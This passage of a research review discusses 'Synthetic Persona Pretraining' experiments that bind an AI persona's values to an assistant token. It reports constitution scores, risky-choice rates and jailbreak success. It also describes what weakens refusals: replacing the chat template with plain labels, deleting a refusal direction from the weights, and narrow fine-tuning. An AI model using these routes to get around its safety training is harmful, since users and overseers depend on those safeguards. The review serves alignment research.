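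How much the base model already has probably varies by trait. Clear, practical explanation is common in ordinary text, and the base model's components hardly changed, so the header may mostly be a new way to activate an existing feature. It is harder to tell whether the AI identity is new, because a recent base model could have learned it from transcripts, and a single axis may not capture it. The preference for harmless tasks seems the most likely to be new, since it was close to zero in most base models and still missing in OLMo after training on example conversations.

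## How training ties a persona to the assistant token

A chat model normally learns to be an assistant and to recognise the assistant header at the same time because, as Lambert explains, every stage of training after the base model relies on the chat template. This makes it hard to tell what ties the persona to the header. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes an experiment that separates the two. Its team, co-led by Julian Minder of the crosscoder study, deliberately put an assistant token into pre-training and controlled what came after it.

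### An assistant token in the middle of a web page

The team started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text and inserted a short comment, which they call a reflection, into about 10% of the documents. Another language model wrote the reflections in the first person, following a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and harm. About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest came from harmless ones. The reflections average 53 tokens each and together make up only 0.55% of the training text.

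Suppose an advertisement claims that a herbal tea can replace insulin. In an invented example of the method, the special assistant token follows this claim, then a reflection such as "I wouldn't want anyone with diabetes to act on this." After that, the advertisement carries on as before. If $x$ is the document, $a$ the assistant token, and $r$ a reflection inserted after word $k$, training minimises

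$$-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_j \ln p(r_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_k,\, a,\, r_{<j}).$$

The training objective has no term for predicting $a$, so the model learns what to write after the token but not when to produce it. The first sum doesn't contain the reflection either, because the team blocked the rest of the document from attending to it. After the claim about insulin, the model therefore has to predict the next line of the advertisement if the token is absent and a reflection if it is present. Only the token distinguishes the two cases, which by design ties the reflective voice closely to it.

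Later training used 300,000 single-exchange conversations in a template where the same token opens every reply. The team uses "persona binding" to mean the attachment of the earlier persona to the assistant role. The idea builds on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion, in five variants that all went through the same later training:

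| Variant | Reflections in pre-training | Constitution questions answered correctly (1.7B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | 26% |
| Filtered | None, and no training on documents flagged as harmful | 30% |
| Early | Throughout | 37% |
| Late | Only in the final stage | 28% |
| Early and late | Throughout, then again in the final stage | 36% |

Each constitution question describes a situation and offers four actions that all look defensible, but only one follows the constitution. Guessing would give 25%, so the smaller models had learned little. At 3 billion parameters, the early variant scored 66.7% and vanilla scored 55.2%.

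The team also used dilemmas with two possible actions and counted how often a model preferred a risky one, such as deceiving someone. Finally, they ran eight sets of jailbreak prompts. For most of these, a jailbreak counts as successful if any of five replies is harmful.

### What persona binding requires

Before the conversation training, the early variant was almost indistinguishable from vanilla. The gap opened afterwards:

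| 3B model | Before conversation training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions, vanilla | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Constitution questions, early | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| Fewer risky choices in early than in vanilla | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

(The prompts were different before and after, so it is safer to compare the variants within a column than to read across a row.)

The team concludes that pre-training can give a persona its values but that later training is needed to turn them into behaviour. However, the base models got these questions as plain text, presumably without the assistant token. If a model has learned to express certain values only after that token, a test without it will miss most of them. Adding the token just before the answer would show whether the values were already there. The plain-text test must have picked up some of them, though, because in the variant with early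 and late reflections, the final stage of pre-training cut risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%.

To find out what binding requires, the team varied the replies in the conversation data and the token that introduces them. They compared the original replies with versions rewritten to express the persona's values in the first person, and the token from pre-training with the marker in a default template. For each change they calculated

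$$(\text{early}_{\text{match}} - \text{early}_{\text{mismatch}}) - (\text{vanilla}_{\text{match}} - \text{vanilla}_{\text{mismatch}}).$$

This is the same kind of interaction as the one between weights and format. It removes any benefit that vanilla also gets, such as learning from better replies.

Matching the replies helped the early variant avoid risky choices far more than it helped vanilla. With mismatched replies, the values from pre-training hardly showed in the model's answers to the dilemmas. Matching the token had only a small effect. The persona seems to attach to the assistant mainly because the later replies resemble the earlier reflections, even though pre-training had tied those reflections to one token.

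Most of the improvement on jailbreaks must come from the rewritten replies themselves, because every variant improved, including vanilla. At 1.7 billion parameters, the five attack success rates fell from between 35.1% and 43.7% to between 13.9% and 19.4%, so vanilla improved by at least 15.7 points. In the 3B variant with early and late reflections, the success rate fell from 39% to 12%, but estimating the effect of binding requires subtracting vanilla's improvement from that drop.

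The small effect of the token conflicts with the team's own earlier results. Before the larger models existed, they had published a post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which the token made all the difference. It gives the change in successful jailbreaks, relative to a model without reflections, for three of the four combinations:

| Later replies | Same token as in pre-training | Different token |
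|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to match the persona | 63% fewer | not tested |
| Ordinary | About 60% fewer | 8% more |

A result for the empty cell could reconcile the two accounts. Perhaps either cue is enough, so the token matters a lot when the replies are ordinary and very little when they match. But the post's figures are less reliable. With rewritten replies, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded against the early variant, which implies about 4.6% for its baseline. The team agreed in the comments that these tests were nearly saturated, so a few extra successes could change the percentages a lot. The later paper's result deserves more weight because it used harder tests and a larger model.

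Leaving out part of the constitution gives better evidence that material from pre-training reaches the assistant. The team removed every conversation that cited a particular article, trained on the rest, and then asked questions that called for that article. Across five such articles, the early variant cited the missing one 21% as often as it did after full training. It had seen the article only in reflections on web pages, yet it cited it when answering a user. Vanilla never did, as expected, since it had never seen the article's number. These runs used the same token throughout, so they can't show whether the knowledge came with the token or with the voice.

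### Replacing the template with plain labels

The team then tested the finished models in a format they had not been trained on. The main text says the team replaced the special token with the word "assistant", but the appendix says they replaced the whole template with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. The appendix is probably right, since it prints the full prompt. The prompt gives five short exchanges about simple facts, such as the capital of France and 12 times 8, before the question.

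In this format, all five variants became much easier to jailbreak, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. The variants' answers to the constitution questions and dilemmas barely changed, and the two with early reflections still scored higher than the other three on both. General capability scores changed by no more than 3 points.

Removing the chat template hurt the early variants more than vanilla on jailbreaks. On the other measures no variant lost much, so the early variants kept their lead. Their values carry over to another format, as do vanilla's weaker ones. These results don't show that early training makes a persona less dependent on the template, because the early variants would have to lose less than vanilla without it.

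The contrast between fragile refusals and stable values may also owe something to how the team measured them. In the dilemmas, the score depends on which action has the higher probability. A model that goes from 90% to 60% in favour of the safe action still counts as choosing it. The jailbreak tests exaggerate small changes instead. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful and the five replies are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

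$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

At 10% per reply, it succeeds 41% of the time. The same loss of influence could therefore have no visible effect in one test and a large effect in the other.

The five example exchanges are another possible cause of the jailbreaks. Each shows the assistant immediately answering a user, which may encourage the model to answer the harmful request too. Putting the same exchanges inside the trained template would separate their effect from that of the format. The prompt also still includes labels for an assistant, so this is a milder test than the bare text in which Maczan's chat models gave fewer disclaimers.

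Refusals may be easier to disrupt than values, whatever the method. When the team deleted from the weights a direction associated with refusals, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed again and the early variants again kept their lead on values. Dependence on the template can't explain that result, because the template was still in place.

### The same reflections without the token

Measuring the token's contribution would require training a model on the same reflections without it. The team tried seven other changes to the early variant at 1.7 billion parameters, including the position of the reflections and the documents that received them, but none removed the token while keeping the reflections' first-person judgements. When the reflections were in the third person, or only summarised the document, the models did about as well as vanilla on the constitution questions. Commentary after an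 assistant token is evidently not enough, and the first-person judgements matter.

Deleting the shared token would make the comparison unfair, because the voice would then change without warning. A better control would introduce the reflections with a meaningless token that never appears again in later training. If that model did just as well, the voice and values would be enough for binding. If it fell back to the vanilla model's level, the shared token would be important for binding.

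The published results are all behavioural, so nobody yet knows whether the persona corresponds to a direction like the Assistant Axis, or when in training such a direction would form. Other researchers can already run some of the missing tests. The Hugging Face page for the early variant's base model, dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, offers eleven checkpoints from different points in pre-training, all with the assistant token in their vocabulary. They could give a checkpoint the same passage with and without the token and compare the activations that follow.

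The training data could also be used to test the persona's identity, which questions about values can't measure directly. About 10% of the reflections include one of five facts about the persona, such as its name or the laboratory that made it. The later conversations include three such facts, among them that its name is Cato. The team planned to check what the models had learned from these facts but dropped the idea. The test could use any fact that appears only in the reflections. If the finished model can state that fact after the assistant token but not after a plain label, that part of its identity depends on the token.

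Results for such small models may not hold for larger ones. Early reflections reduced risky choices by 18.2 points at 3 billion parameters but by only 2.2 at 1.7 billion, so the clearest evidence for binding comes from a single model size. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter comparison with different random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

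### Training in one format, using another

Yun and colleagues found that a model can lose what it learned in a template when the template is removed. Fine-tuning a chat model without its template can also weaken what it learned earlier. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that teaching chat models new facts from plain sentences without the template strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The paper's final method presents every sentence as a user message and leaves the assistant's turn unused.

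They mention this only in passing when describing their method, and they give no figures, but it means training on text outside the chat template can still affect the assistant. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on plain documents could change how the assistant behaves, even if none of the documents contain an assistant header.

Ordinary words can also link a persona to the assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AIs to the pre-training data, and the prompt "You are an AI assistant" was enough to bring out the effect. Their documents describe how an AI behaves, whereas a reflection shows the persona speaking.

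Tice and colleagues also tried long stories about characters called "special tokens", but these worked less well. One of the researchers suspects that the stories were the problem, since they contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of behaviour as the main documents. The result doesn't show that it is harder to attach a character to an unfamiliar name.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues had not tested their method on frontier models or after the training that teaches models to reason. Persona binding has the same gap, since the team tested it only after supervised training on conversations. Even modest further training can weaken it. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the variant, and early reflections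 gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety conversations brought the rate back to about 2%.
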